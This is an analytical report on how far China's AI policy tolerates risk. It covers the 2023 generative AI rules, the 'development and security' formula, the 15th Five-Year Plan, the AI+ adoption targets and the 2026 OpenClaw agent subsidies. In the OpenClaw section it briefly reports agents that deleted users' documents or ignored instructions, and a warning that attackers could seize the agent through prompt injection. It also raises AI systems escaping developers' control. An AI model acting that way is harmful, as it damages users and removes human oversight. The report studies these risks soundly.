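Companies and academics objected in public and in private. About two weeks after the draft appeared, Renmin University in Beijing held a conference on it, where Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, said that the demand for accuracy conflicted with the way generative AI works and that regulators should begin by pursuing illegal uses. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry, similarly objected to a blanket demand for truthful data and outputs. Baidu had a direct interest, since it had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft came out. Singer and Sheehan report that Baidu also lobbied quietly.

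Support came from the top of the Party while the comment period was still open. On 28 April the Politburo called for attention to developing general-purpose AI, fostering an environment that favours innovation, and preventing risks. Kawashima thinks the statement was very probably made with the draft in mind, and notes that it puts development and innovation before risk. The CAC approved the revised text on 23 May, only six weeks after publishing the draft. Kawashima infers that officials who favoured AI development had pushed back hard, and suggests that the armed forces may have been among them because they also want advanced AI. The military's involvement is speculation, but the six additional signatures on the final rules fit his general account.

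Singer and Sheehan explain why the critics were listened to, and place the episode within a longer cycle of loosening and tightening. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had shown that Chinese companies were behind in a technology in which many in the Party believed they had caught up. By their figures, the economy grew only 3.1 percent in 2022 and property investment fell 10 percent. In October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of the chips needed to train large models. Chinese stockpiles and new chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules later softened the effect, but nobody knew at the time that they would.

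### What "insecurity" meant in July 2023

The "insecurity" in Zhang Linghan's headline most naturally means the weakness of a country that cannot keep up. At the time, Chinese companies trailed an American one, growth was poor, and Washington had shown that it could cut off essential parts. A rule that prevented companies from lawfully launching chatbots would have made all of this worse.

Most of the duties in the CAC's April draft concerned what models said, what data they learned from and who was using them. Neither that draft nor the July text has a clause on loss of control. In choosing the July text, officials gave up some control over content and data in return for faster growth, but they did not have to decide how much risk of losing control of AI they would accept. Someone who greatly feared that risk could still have supported the July text and used the slogan to defend it.

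The government may still have given up something of value to the public. A duty of accuracy protects someone who asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, as well as a Party that dislikes false statements about itself. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), argues that the Interim Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and that their neglected function is to enable the industry, by giving companies information and helping to coordinate them. If she is right, the change is evidence that the government tolerates accidents in use, but only weak evidence, because no company could have met the standard the CAC abandoned.

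### Zhang Linghan's position and later uses

Zhang Linghan used the slogan to head an article about a binding regulation, and she has also worked on a stricter legal framework. In March 2024 a group she led, with members from seven universities and research institutes, published a proposal for a national AI law. Kawashima describes the proposal as containing principles of safety, transparency and non-discrimination, duties for developers and providers, and a chapter on users' rights. It also includes subsidies, tax relief and support for open-source models, and Kawashima considers the promotion of industry its main feature. Zhang evidently wants both regulation and growth. Because the proposal is a legal draft written by a group, it is weak evidence of how likely she thinks a catastrophe is or how much risk of one she would accept.

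The slogan was still in use when Gong Ke gave his interview in October 2026, but by then it referred to AI development in general rather than the 2023 rules.

The state press has also printed the opposite advice. In February 2026, China Daily ran an interview with Zeng Yi under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The occasion was an open letter in which scientists called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence. A similar letter had provoked Zhou Hongyi three years earlier.

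### Using the slogan against other rules

The slogan does not say what should be developed, so anyone can use it against any rule that slows AI down, regardless of how it was used before. A company could quote it against a requirement to test whether models can help make biological weapons, just as Zhou used it against a pause. Officials who hear it may know nothing of its use in 2023, but the phrase is familiar, so an objection that quotes it sounds loyal.

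Even so, the slogan doesn't settle how strict a safety rule should be. It compares development with no development, and very few safety rules would bring development to a halt. A person can believe that stopping would be the worst outcome and still want six months of testing before each release. The slogan rules out a permanent ban and perhaps a long pause, but it doesn't resolve the more common question of whether a particular delay is justified.

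The exemption for research is a more concrete reason for concern. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies from the Measures if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The draft had also referred to services for the public, but it named research and development in the same sentence and left unclear whether the rules covered them. In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development", 2023), three lawyers at Han Kun welcomed the change, writing that it greatly reduced the compliance burden during research and reassured companies that wanted to use AI internally.

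A laboratory can therefore train a model more capable than any on the market and use it internally to work on the laboratory's own code without any obligations under these rules. If the laboratory later opens a service to the public, the rules on training data apply, and the security assessment may too. But an AI system could escape its developers' control during training or internal use, before any of these rules apply.

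In 2023 this gap probably looked harmless. Zhou estimated that Chinese companies were two years behind, and the most capable models in the world were American. Singer and Sheehan judge that DeepSeek-R1 brought Chinese models to the frontier in early 2025. The same exemption then covered far more capable systems than those its drafters were dealing with.

Other Chinese documents do cover some of this research. Kawashima points to 2021 ethical norms under which AI developers should keep their systems controllable, and to ethics review rules that took effect in December 2023. The review rules require outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings where safety or health is at risk. Whether that category would cover a general-purpose model on a company's own servers depends on how reviewers interpret it.

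Kawashima observes that the European Union's AI Act also exempts development before a product reaches the market, and few people consider the EU reckless about AI. He adds that the AI laws Chinese academics have proposed would cover research and development as well as public services.

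## What balancing development and security means

The formula 统筹发展和安全 has far more authority than the slogan about not developing, because it appears in Party Congress reports and five-year plans. Fazhan (发展) is development, he (和) is "and", and anquan (安全) covers both safety and security. The verb, tongchou (统筹), combines characters for drawing things together and planning. It means roughly "to plan as a whole", and does not imply weighing one thing against another. Translators who write "balance" suggest that more development means less security. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version of the current plan, uses "Ensuring both development and security", which suggests that nobody needs to choose between them. The Chinese verb allows either interpretation.

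Planners also use tongchou for other conflicting goals. In the Chinese text of the plan, the government promises to tongchou development and emission cuts. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that clean electricity will likely cover all new demand, but that the state will do little or nothing to displace coal. China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, so it could replace coal faster, but closing mines would eliminate jobs and reduce tax revenue. In this case, planning two goals as a whole has meant pursuing both where they are compatible and postponing any choice between them.

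The variant 发展和安全并重 is more definite, since bingzhong (并重) means giving two things equal weight. Its effect depends on which of the two had priority before. In economic planning, where growth already ranked first, equal weight gives security a higher priority. In the generative AI rules of July 2023, it gave development a higher priority, because the CAC's draft had mostly been about control.

### How security joined development

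*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) recounts that when Deng Xiaoping took power in 1978, he made science and technology the driver of his plans to modernise agriculture, industry and defence. On a tour of southern China in early 1992, Deng said that "development is the hard truth" (发展才是硬道理), using the same emphatic 才 as Caixin's headline for Gong Ke. He was answering Party conservatives who distrusted markets, not talking about the hazards of technology, at a time when reform had stalled after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989.

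In February 1989 Deng also told the American president, George H. W. Bush, that China's overriding need was stability, without which it would achieve nothing and lose what it had gained. His successors continued to put growth first. In a document reproduced in CECC's *CCP's 11th Five-Year Program Proposal (Chinese Text)* (2005), the Central Committee called development the Party's "first task" in governing the country.

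In April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new National Security Commission, Xi Jinping said that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition of development. The 2017 Party Congress report described coordinating the two as a major principle of Party rule. The formula entered five-year planning only on 29 October 2020, when the Central Committee adopted the Party's proposal for the 14th plan, ending the six-year gap that Wang had noticed.

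The formula of coordinating development and security has since become more prominent in China's five-year plans. In the 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, it headed the part on domestic security and was included in a general principle about systematic thinking. After the Central Committee met in October 2025 to prepare the next plan, a Xinhua commentary called for better coordination of "two major matters", development and security. According to Janes, the National People's Congress adopted the 15th plan at the end of its session of 5 to 12 March 2026. CGTN's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan highlights digital intelligence and human development* (2026) reported that the government published the text the next day. The 15th plan lists coordinating development and security as one of six principles for the whole plan.

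Under this principle, officials should strengthen security while developing and seek development in secure conditions. They should also practise "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which means preparing for the worst case. But this principle is the last of the six, and the guiding philosophy stated before them still makes economic construction the central task.

### The wording for AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

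Chapter 14 of the plan, on data and AI governance, opens with tongchou, but here officials must coordinate "promoting development" with "standardised management" (促进发展和规范管理相统筹). Anquan (safety or security) appears just afterwards, as one of three qualities of the environment the government wants to create, along with benefit and fairness. The chapter therefore pairs growth with regulation, which officials can adjust as they please, rather than directly with security.

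In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government promises to strengthen algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessments. It also wants a system for managing AI risks throughout a product's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) traces this language to Xi's remarks at the Politburo study session of April 2025. The newsletter finds that the plan covers safety much more than the 14th plan did, which mentioned safety technology only briefly. But the only concrete risks the drafters name are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

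The drafters ask researchers to explore paths to 通用人工智能. AI Safety in China notes that the term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose". If the drafters meant AGI, they set a goal without naming the dangers specific to AGI.

The government will "fully implement" AI+, but it will only "promote the establishment" of the system for managing AI risks. The weaker wording may only reflect that AI+ already existed and the risk system did not. Biotechnology is a better comparison. In the chapter on public safety, the government promises "strict" supervision of biotechnology research as well as its applications, but says nothing equivalent about AI research.

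The plan's last chapter requires officials to assign responsibility for tasks that protect security, whereas for industrial development they need only create favourable conditions. On paper, this binds officials more firmly to security tasks. But the production targets under the plan's national security goal are for food and energy, set at about 725 million tonnes of grain and energy equivalent to 5.8 billion tonnes of coal. The chapters on AI set no numerical targets for safety or adoption, though the State Council had already set adoption targets in its AI+ document of August 2025.

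Elsewhere in the plan, the government wants to use AI to provide security, through early warning, command and emergency response. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported that the draft stressed safe deployment in government offices but gave no details of how the rules on AI would change.

### Maxims that put safety first

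Chinese leaders have other maxims that do rank safety above growth. On 3 June 2013 a fire at a poultry plant in Jilin province killed 121 people. Three days later Xi issued an instruction that development must never sacrifice human lives, and called this a red line.

The red line led to real duties. After a pipeline explosion in Qingdao that November, Xi added that whoever manages an industry, a business or its production must also manage its safety. Legislators wrote this into the Work Safety Law in 2021, and the 15th plan repeats it, along with a rule that local Party secretaries, as well as local governments, must answer for accidents. The official count of deaths from work accidents fell from about 69,000 in 2013 to about 21,000 in 2023, although part of the fall is because officials narrowed the definition in 2016.

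However, the red line did not prevent the explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin in August 2015, which left 173 people dead or missing. The warehouse stood too close to homes, and officials had helped its owners get around the rules. Courts later convicted 49 people, about half of them officials. Such punishment gives officials a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide them, which is the habit Drexel and Kelley fear most. It is also of little use against an accident too large for anyone to put right.

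"People first, life first" (人民至上、生命至上) became the maxim of China's Covid policy in 2020. For almost three years officials enforced lockdowns in its name at great economic cost. In December 2022, after street protests and a year of poor growth, the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. It counted about 60,000 Covid-related deaths in hospitals in the first five weeks, a figure many experts thought too low. The maxim still appears in the 15th plan's section on emergencies.

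The government has been much steadier about political security. Under the plan, officials must put defending it "in first place" (摆在首位), including protecting the Party's rule, the political system and its ideology. The plan does not explicitly rank AI safety in this way.

### A trade-off whose weights move

If development and security compete, the formula means that leaders should adjust the weight of each as circumstances change. Singer and Sheehan give the most detailed version of this interpretation. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods and argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak.

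| Period | Chinese leaders' view of their technology | Economy | Policy | Leading body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, penalties for technology companies | CAC |
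| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softer generative AI rules | CAC and NDRC |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | At the frontier, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half | Labelling rules and a drive for adoption | Unclear in July 2025 |

The theory concerns how much control holds back the industry. In 2017 China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11 to 48 percent, and regulators mostly left the industry alone so that it could catch up. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party thought that strict rules would no longer hold them back. The government stopped the share listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion, and ruined a private tutoring industry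 worth tens of billions of dollars. ChatGPT then destroyed that confidence, and the government softened its rules for AI. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) under the softened rules in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

Singer and Sheehan's account fits the policy shifts of 2020 and late 2022 well, but four periods are few for testing a theory with two causes. They write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but their figures show that growth was healthy in the first period, when regulators did little, and fell to 2.3 percent in 2020, when the crackdown began. Confidence in Chinese technology explains the policy changes better than growth does.

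Angela Huyue Zhang suggests another cause in her contribution to the DigiChina forum. The 15th plan includes "trigger-based regulation", which she explains as letting a new technology spread and intervening quickly once it causes concrete problems. China treated its early internet companies this way and has treated generative AI similarly. The rules on recommendation algorithms also fit this pattern, since hundreds of millions of people were already using the algorithms every day when the rules arrived. If Zhang is right, regulators were reacting to visible problems, however strong or weak China felt. That should worry anyone who fears a loss of control, because waiting for visible harm is safe only if the harm can still be undone.

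The swings also involved particular kinds of security. In the crackdown, the government reasserted its power over information, data and rich companies. Neither the crackdown nor the softening of 2023 required it to decide how much weight to give catastrophic risk.

### Security as the condition of development

Xi's 2014 sentence supports a different interpretation, in which security is the political condition that lets development continue. Deng told Bush that growth is impossible without order, and the Party's rule in turn becomes less secure if the economy doesn't grow. The 15th plan's principle similarly ends with a new "security architecture" that safeguards the new pattern of development.

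Zhu Qichao's *AI Empowerment of National Security* applies this thinking to AI. Zhu argues that building AI is itself a way of protecting the nation, because AI helps a state detect dangers early and dependence on other countries' technology makes a country more vulnerable. He rejects the views that AI is merely a tool for security work or merely a threat. He also warns that several AI systems working together may behave in ways nobody can predict, and he wants engineers to weigh performance against controllability so that progress can last.

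Some policies serve both development and security. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the DigiChina forum that the 15th Five-Year Plan is more security-driven than the 14th, and pointed to its emphasis on domestically made chips and software. A domestic chip industry would add to growth and protect China from American export controls.

The history of censorship is the best evidence for this interpretation. If political security were just one goal to be traded off against others, we would expect officials to have relaxed it considerably in 2023, when growth was poor and China was behind in AI. Instead, they softened the demand for accuracy but kept the bans on subversion and separatism.

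But the two aims sometimes conflict, and then repeating that each supports the other doesn't help. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, defends China's approach as "two hands, both strong", an echo of another of Deng's sayings. Yao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, concedes that risks could get out of control if innovation outpaces governance, and that poor governance could stifle innovation. He proposes building in safeguards at every stage from research to operation. That is sensible, but he doesn't say whether development or security should give way when a safeguard is expensive. Rebecca Arcesati, in her half of Arcesati and Creemers, says the two aims both reinforce and compete with each other, and adds that this tension is far from unique to China.

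She is probably right, and the record suggests that each interpretation applies to a different kind of safety. The Party treats its own security as a minimum that it will not trade away. It gives other kinds of safety, such as the accuracy of chatbots, more or less weight depending on circumstances. The wording of the 15th plan doesn't make clear whether the Party treats loss of control like political security or like chatbot accuracy.

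### A dangerous model that makes money

Suppose a Chinese company has a model that earns billions of yuan a year, and tests suggest it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If balancing development and security means trading one off against the other, the regulators' response would depend mostly on when this happened. In 2021, when growth was 8.4 percent and leaders were confident in the country's technology, regulators would probably have withdrawn the model. In early 2023, they would have been tempted to leave it on sale and ask for improvements.

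If development depends on security, the date matters less than whether leaders see a threat to public order. After Covid, they would readily see an epidemic as such a threat, so they would probably stop the model in either year if they heard about the tests and believed the results. Otherwise, they would have strong reason to let the company continue, because slow growth also threatens public order.

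The same holds for a model that might escape human control. If nobody can correct an AI system, the Party can't either, and few things should alarm a government so concerned with control more than that. A leader who took the danger seriously would have a strong motive to act, but one who thought it was science fiction would see only a successful product.

If regulators let a dangerous model stay on sale, the two interpretations would explain it differently. The trade-off view implies that they knew of the danger and accepted it, which is risk tolerance. The other view implies that they probably did not recognize the danger. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know what the regulators had read before they decided. No such case is publicly known in China.

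### Events since mid-2025

Singer and Sheehan's July 2025 account left open how the fourth period would turn out. They thought technological confidence and growth were pointing in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, and they saw early signs of tighter control. Officials were screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees had reportedly handed in their passports.

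Since then the government has continued to both promote and regulate AI. The State Council issued its AI+ document in August 2025, and rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, legislators added language on AI safety to the Cybersecurity Law that year. In March 2026 the premier's annual work report mentioned AI governance for the first time and called for faster adoption of AI agents. Even the NDRC asked for quicker work on a framework to prevent AI risks. A comprehensive AI law was unlikely soon, according to the newsletter.

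Local governments have copied this combination of development and security. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued on 31 July, sets targets for 2030 of more than 90 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents and a largely complete system of safety governance. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) likewise describes a domestic policy that combines building capability with regulatory guardrails.

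These events neither confirm nor refute the four-period theory. With confidence high and growth weak, the theory allows for tightening, loosening or a mixture, and a mixture followed. The events suggest that a single scale from loose to tight is too simple, since the state can push AI into hospitals and factories while adding rules on labels and registration. Some new controls also don't reduce the danger from AI, such as taking engineers' passports, which protects secrets but doesn't make their models safer.

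### What the formula reveals about tolerance

Chinese leaders had the formula of "balancing development and security" throughout the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. They wrote a version that gives the two equal weight into the softened rules of 2023, and used the formula again in 2026 for a plan that expands both AI and its regulation. Like the slogan about not developing, the formula is therefore about as likely to appear whether China's risk tolerance is high or low (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so its use in a speech about AI is very weak evidence of either.

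A change in the wording could be more informative. The Party ranks its aims explicitly when it wants to. It calls economic construction the "central task", puts political security "in first place", and treats human life as a "red line". If the Central Committee gave human control of AI one of these ranks and held named officials responsible for it, as it did for factory safety, it would give its own regulators a reason to obstruct growth, which a risk-tolerant government would be unlikely to do.

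## What the AI+ initiative orders and how it is carried out

The AI+ initiative is better evidence of Chinese priorities than the slogan or the formula, because the State Council attached numbers and dates to it and ordered officials to act. The order is Document No. 11 of 2025, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which came out on 26 August of that year. Every provincial government and every ministry must help bring AI into six fields:

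| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for research, shared scientific datasets |
| Industry | AI in design, production and services, smart farm machinery |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, household robots, companion apps |
| Public well-being | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, care for the elderly |
| Governance | AI in government offices, disaster response and environmental monitoring |
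| Global cooperation | Open-source models, help for developing countries, a role for the United Nations |

The State Council promises eight supporting measures: better models, more data, more computing power, sites for testing applications, open-source software, training, money and laws, and security. It aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, it aims for China to have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy and smart society".

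The drafters wanted AI adopted faster in some sectors than in others. They wrote "accelerate" and "vigorously develop" about farms and factories, but said AI should enter medical diagnosis "in an orderly fashion" and government offices in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". The cautious wording imposes no specific duty, but it suggests that the drafters considered where mistakes would do the most harm. They included no such caution for companion apps. The State Council wants officials to make full use of AI for emotional comfort, although the CAC's 2023 draft rules would have required providers to guard all users against dependence.

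### What counts as adoption

The State Council did not define the penetration rate. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, noted that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure it. In the Chinese text, the rate covers smart devices, agents "and so on" (等), so the list of things to count is open-ended. The 70 percent figure could refer to people, households, companies or devices sold.

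In 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other departments introduced national standards that grade AI devices by how intelligent they are, as China Electronics News (2026) reported. The grades could be used to decide which devices count, but not to determine the total.

Official statistics on adoption differ widely. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) quoted an NDRC figure of more than 80 percent for "key industries" without explaining what the NDRC counted. Two days later Economic Daily (2026), in *数智浪潮重塑千行百业*, gave much lower figures for manufacturing.

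| 2026 figure | What it describes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | "Overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries | Xinhua |
| 34.2% | Use of AI in key applications at larger manufacturers, first half of the year | Economic Daily |
| Over 30% | Adoption of AI among larger manufacturers, end of September | Economic Daily |
| 10.6% | Companies that use large models to change how they do business | Economic Daily |

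An industry might count as "penetrated" once a few of its companies use AI, which would explain the highest figure, but that is a guess.

This vagueness limits what we can learn about risk from the targets. The State Council counts AI phones and connected cars as smart devices, so people will raise the adoption rate by replacing their old phones. A city could report 90 percent adoption whether or not it had given AI agents control of something dangerous, such as a chemical plant.

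### The clauses on risk

In point 10 of the document, the State Council tells officials to improve the systems for managing "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in AI applications. This is the closest the document comes to an explicit statement of risk tolerance. The Liaoning provincial government's AI plan, *辽宁省促进人工智能创新发展实施方案* (2025), has a similar clause next to one on training civil servants, which suggests that the purpose is to protect officials whose experiments fail.

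Whether such protection is reckless depends on the experiment. If superiors punish an official for trying an AI scheduling system that wastes a month's work, that official may never try anything again. But excusing an official who let an untested system choose drug doses would be dangerous. The State Council set no limit on the faults that officials should tolerate, though the management systems it wants could include one.

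Point 13 covers money and law. The State Council wants to refine AI laws and codes of ethics, and to "optimize" security assessment and filing, which could mean making these checks more thorough or quicker. Liaoning's officials evidently had speed in mind, because their plan promises to optimise the filing of models and algorithms in the same sentence as it promises faster approvals for test sites. The State Council mentions risk in point 13 only in the sense of financial losses on investments.

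Point 14 covers security and names three dangers: opaque models, hallucinations and bias. The list omits loss of control, help with making weapons, and unemployment, although the State Council asks elsewhere for assessments of the risk to jobs. Officials must set up systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, but the State Council set no deadline, numerical target or lead agency for this work.

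Point 14 doesn't mention loss of control, but this doesn't prove that nobody is preparing for it, since an emergency response system would be useful in almost any AI accident, including a loss of control. But an official who consults point 14 to learn what to prepare for will think of chatbots inventing facts.

### From Beijing to a city

The NDRC coordinates AI+, and ministries and provinces adapt it to their own conditions. On 29 August 2025, three days after the AI+ document came out, the NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised more investment in AI, including money from local government special bonds (China Daily, 2025). At the same briefing he promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" (Fortune, *China warns against disorderly competition AI race*, 2025), signalling to local officials that they should not all rush after the money.

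In January 2026 eight central bodies, including the CAC and the NDRC, published a plan for factories. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets 2027 targets of 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 typical applications. It encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models. The eight bodies promised only to "explore" mechanisms for registering agents, checking their identity and managing their access.

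Many local governments had started before Beijing issued its order. The Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* reports almost a decade of local trials before AI+ appeared in central policy. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, issued its plan on 5 June 2025, eleven weeks before the State Council adopted Document No. 11. By 2027 the province aims to have a core AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), more than 300 sizeable AI companies and at least 100 applications that others can copy.

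The head of Liaoning's government leads the work, and the provincial development and reform commission coordinates it. Each of the province's 14 cities gets its own plan. Fuxin, Tieling and Chaoyang are to try AI in wind and solar power. Anshan, Benxi and several others are to demonstrate it in steelmaking, mining, oil and chemicals.

The plan requires whoever manages an industry to also manage its AI applications (管行业同时管场景). The wording is almost the same as that of Xi's 2013 safety rule, but Liaoning's officials used it to make managers responsible for adoption.

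The last numbered item in Liaoning's plan gives safety and innovation equal weight and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Six provincial bodies share this task, with the cyberspace office listed fifth, whereas most of the fields of application have a single lead department. If an AI system fails in a steelworks, each of the six can plausibly say that another was responsible for monitoring it.

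The way superiors judge local leaders can also discourage caution. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin lists four measures: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). A mayor who puts AI into 50 clinics can report it the same year but gets no credit for preventing a misdiagnosis. The stability measure gives the mayor a reason to prevent accidents that would cause protests, but also a reason to keep quiet about smaller ones.

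Provinces have tended to add to Beijing's targets. Jiangsu's January 2026 plan repeats the 90 percent adoption rate for 2030 and adds a target of an AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's Jiangsu unveils AI action plan to boost smart economy* (2026). Neighbouring Zhejiang is aiming for more than 1 trillion yuan in core AI revenue by 2027, as reported in Jiemian's *Zhejiang targets 1 trillion yuan in AI industry revenue by 2027*. For comparison, Economic Daily puts the country's entire core AI industry at just over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Even if the definitions differ, the provinces are clearly competing with one another.

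Some of this activity is for show. In Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*, an official in an eastern province says "you have to talk about AI all the time", or you may seem to lag behind. Her city has an AI task force with nine working groups. Her government pushed DeepSeek hard in 2025, but she and her colleagues now mostly use another company's chatbot, and she finds AI useful for writing official documents. Such adoption wastes money but rarely endangers anyone.

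### The OpenClaw subsidies of March 2026

In March 2026 several Chinese local governments promoted the AI agent OpenClaw while central agencies were warning about it. OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, can operate a user's computer and carry out commands while the user is away. By mid-March China had about 85,000 active copies and the United States had 48,900, according to figures in the Council on Foreign Relations article *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026).

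On 7 March the Longgang district of Shenzhen published draft measures to support businesses built on OpenClaw. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) put Shenzhen's project subsidies at up to 2 million yuan and its seed funding at up to 10 million. A high-tech zone in Wuxi followed on 9 March with subsidies of up to 5 million. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) counted six districts that issued drafts with nearly identical offers within a week.

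*Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*, by Baptista for Reuters, reports that regulators were already warning about the agent's access to personal data when Wuxi acted. On 10 March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that attackers could take full control of OpenClaw because it has extensive permissions and weak default settings. The warning, summarised in Caixin Global's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026), cited cases of malicious plug-ins, operating errors and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. MIIT issued guidelines for safer use, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). On 14 March Longgang nevertheless held an OpenClaw conference, where engineers from the AI company Moonshot installed OpenClaw free for attendees and handed out trial access to Kimi Claw, Moonshot's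 own version.

The central government's warnings advised users on safe use but did not impose a general ban, and the subsidies were still drafts. According to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*, government agencies and state-owned enterprises reportedly received stricter warnings not to install OpenClaw on work devices, while the authorities seemed to tolerate local experiments. Private users had to judge the danger for themselves. Some, known as "lobster victims" after the program's logo, reported that their agents had deleted documents or failed to follow instructions.

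Chinese companies soon offered versions that ran on Chinese models and kept data in China or on the user's own machine. According to Nikkei Asia, this should meet many of Beijing's concerns about data security. These changes don't prevent an agent from misunderstanding an instruction and deleting the wrong folder, so they improve anquan more in the sense of security than safety.

In early May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued national opinions that encourage the safe use of agents and describe 19 applications. This fits Angela Huyue Zhang's account of regulators who let a technology spread and step in once it causes problems. The response took about two months, and the reported harm was mostly the kind people can recover from.

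The episode is fair evidence that the central government will accept known security risks to private users in return for faster adoption, but weak evidence that it would accept a catastrophe. The districts are more troubling, because their officials would have the same reasons to promote a far more dangerous agent and might not recognise that it was more dangerous.

### Waste, unemployment and unrest

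Chinese critics of AI+ complain mainly about waste. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects their objections. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences saw no need for every province and city to do the same work, and feared overcapacity and bad debts. Pan Helin, an economist who advises MIIT, warned that blind local support for new industries would lead to the same problems. In July 2025, Xi questioned at a conference on cities whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The many local plans published since then suggest that his question had limited effect.

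Some of these critics think AI is less useful than its promoters claim, and none say that AI+ will cause a disaster. Fu quotes Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, who said in April 2025 that large models were still far from being real tools of production. A regulator who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to fear it, and may let it spread because they see little risk rather than because they are willing to tolerate a lot of it.

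A few advisers have asked for a slower pace where mistakes would do more harm. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could go first, but that education, healthcare and public governance should not be rushed.

Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, describes two ways the plan could go wrong. One is that it fails because local governments are short of money, duplicate one another's projects or run into technical obstacles. China would then have wasted several years and would need another source of growth.

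Singer worries more about what happens if the initiative succeeds. If AI spreads as fast as the Party hopes, it could destroy jobs faster than the state can respond, above all for graduates, who might no longer be needed at 22 in the profession they began preparing for at 18. Singer also reports that experts working with TC260, a Chinese standards body, have discussed emotional dependence on AI companions and the chance that openly available models could help novices make biological weapons.

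Mass unemployment among graduates would threaten social stability and therefore political security, where the Party tolerates the least risk. China's leaders are unlikely to have knowingly accepted that risk to meet an adoption target. More probably, they expect AI to create enough new jobs or think they can slow its spread in time. They may be wrong on both counts, but in that case they would have misjudged the risk.

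### Wide use and more capable models

AI+ is mostly about diffusion, the spread of existing AI, which carries different risks from building more capable models. As more people use AI, its small failures add up. Economic Daily reports that more than 700 million people in China use generative AI. If, hypothetically, each asked one question a day and one answer in a million did serious harm, there would be more than 700 harmful answers a day. A doctor, a manager or a court could often limit the damage from each one, and a hospital could stop using the model.

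A new frontier model may have abilities that its developers have not discovered, so a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. That failure could happen inside the laboratory, before any customer had used the model. Slower adoption in factories would not prevent it, because a country could build a dangerous model even if few of its people used AI. A country could also adopt AI widely without training a frontier model.

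The two are still connected. An agent with access to government files or factory controls gives any model inside it more power to do harm. The Chinese versions of OpenClaw showed that a company can replace that model and keep the rest of the system, so permissions that people granted to a weak model may pass to a much stronger one. Customers also provide money and data for the next generation of models. The experts in Economic Daily present this as an advantage of AI+, a loop in which applications drive innovation.

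Document No. 11 also includes some direct support for more capable models. The State Council wants them to handle more complex tasks and wants breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. But it set two targets for how widely people should use AI and none for how capable the models should become. AI+ is therefore direct evidence about China's tolerance of accidents in use, but only indirect evidence about its tolerance of losing control of AI.

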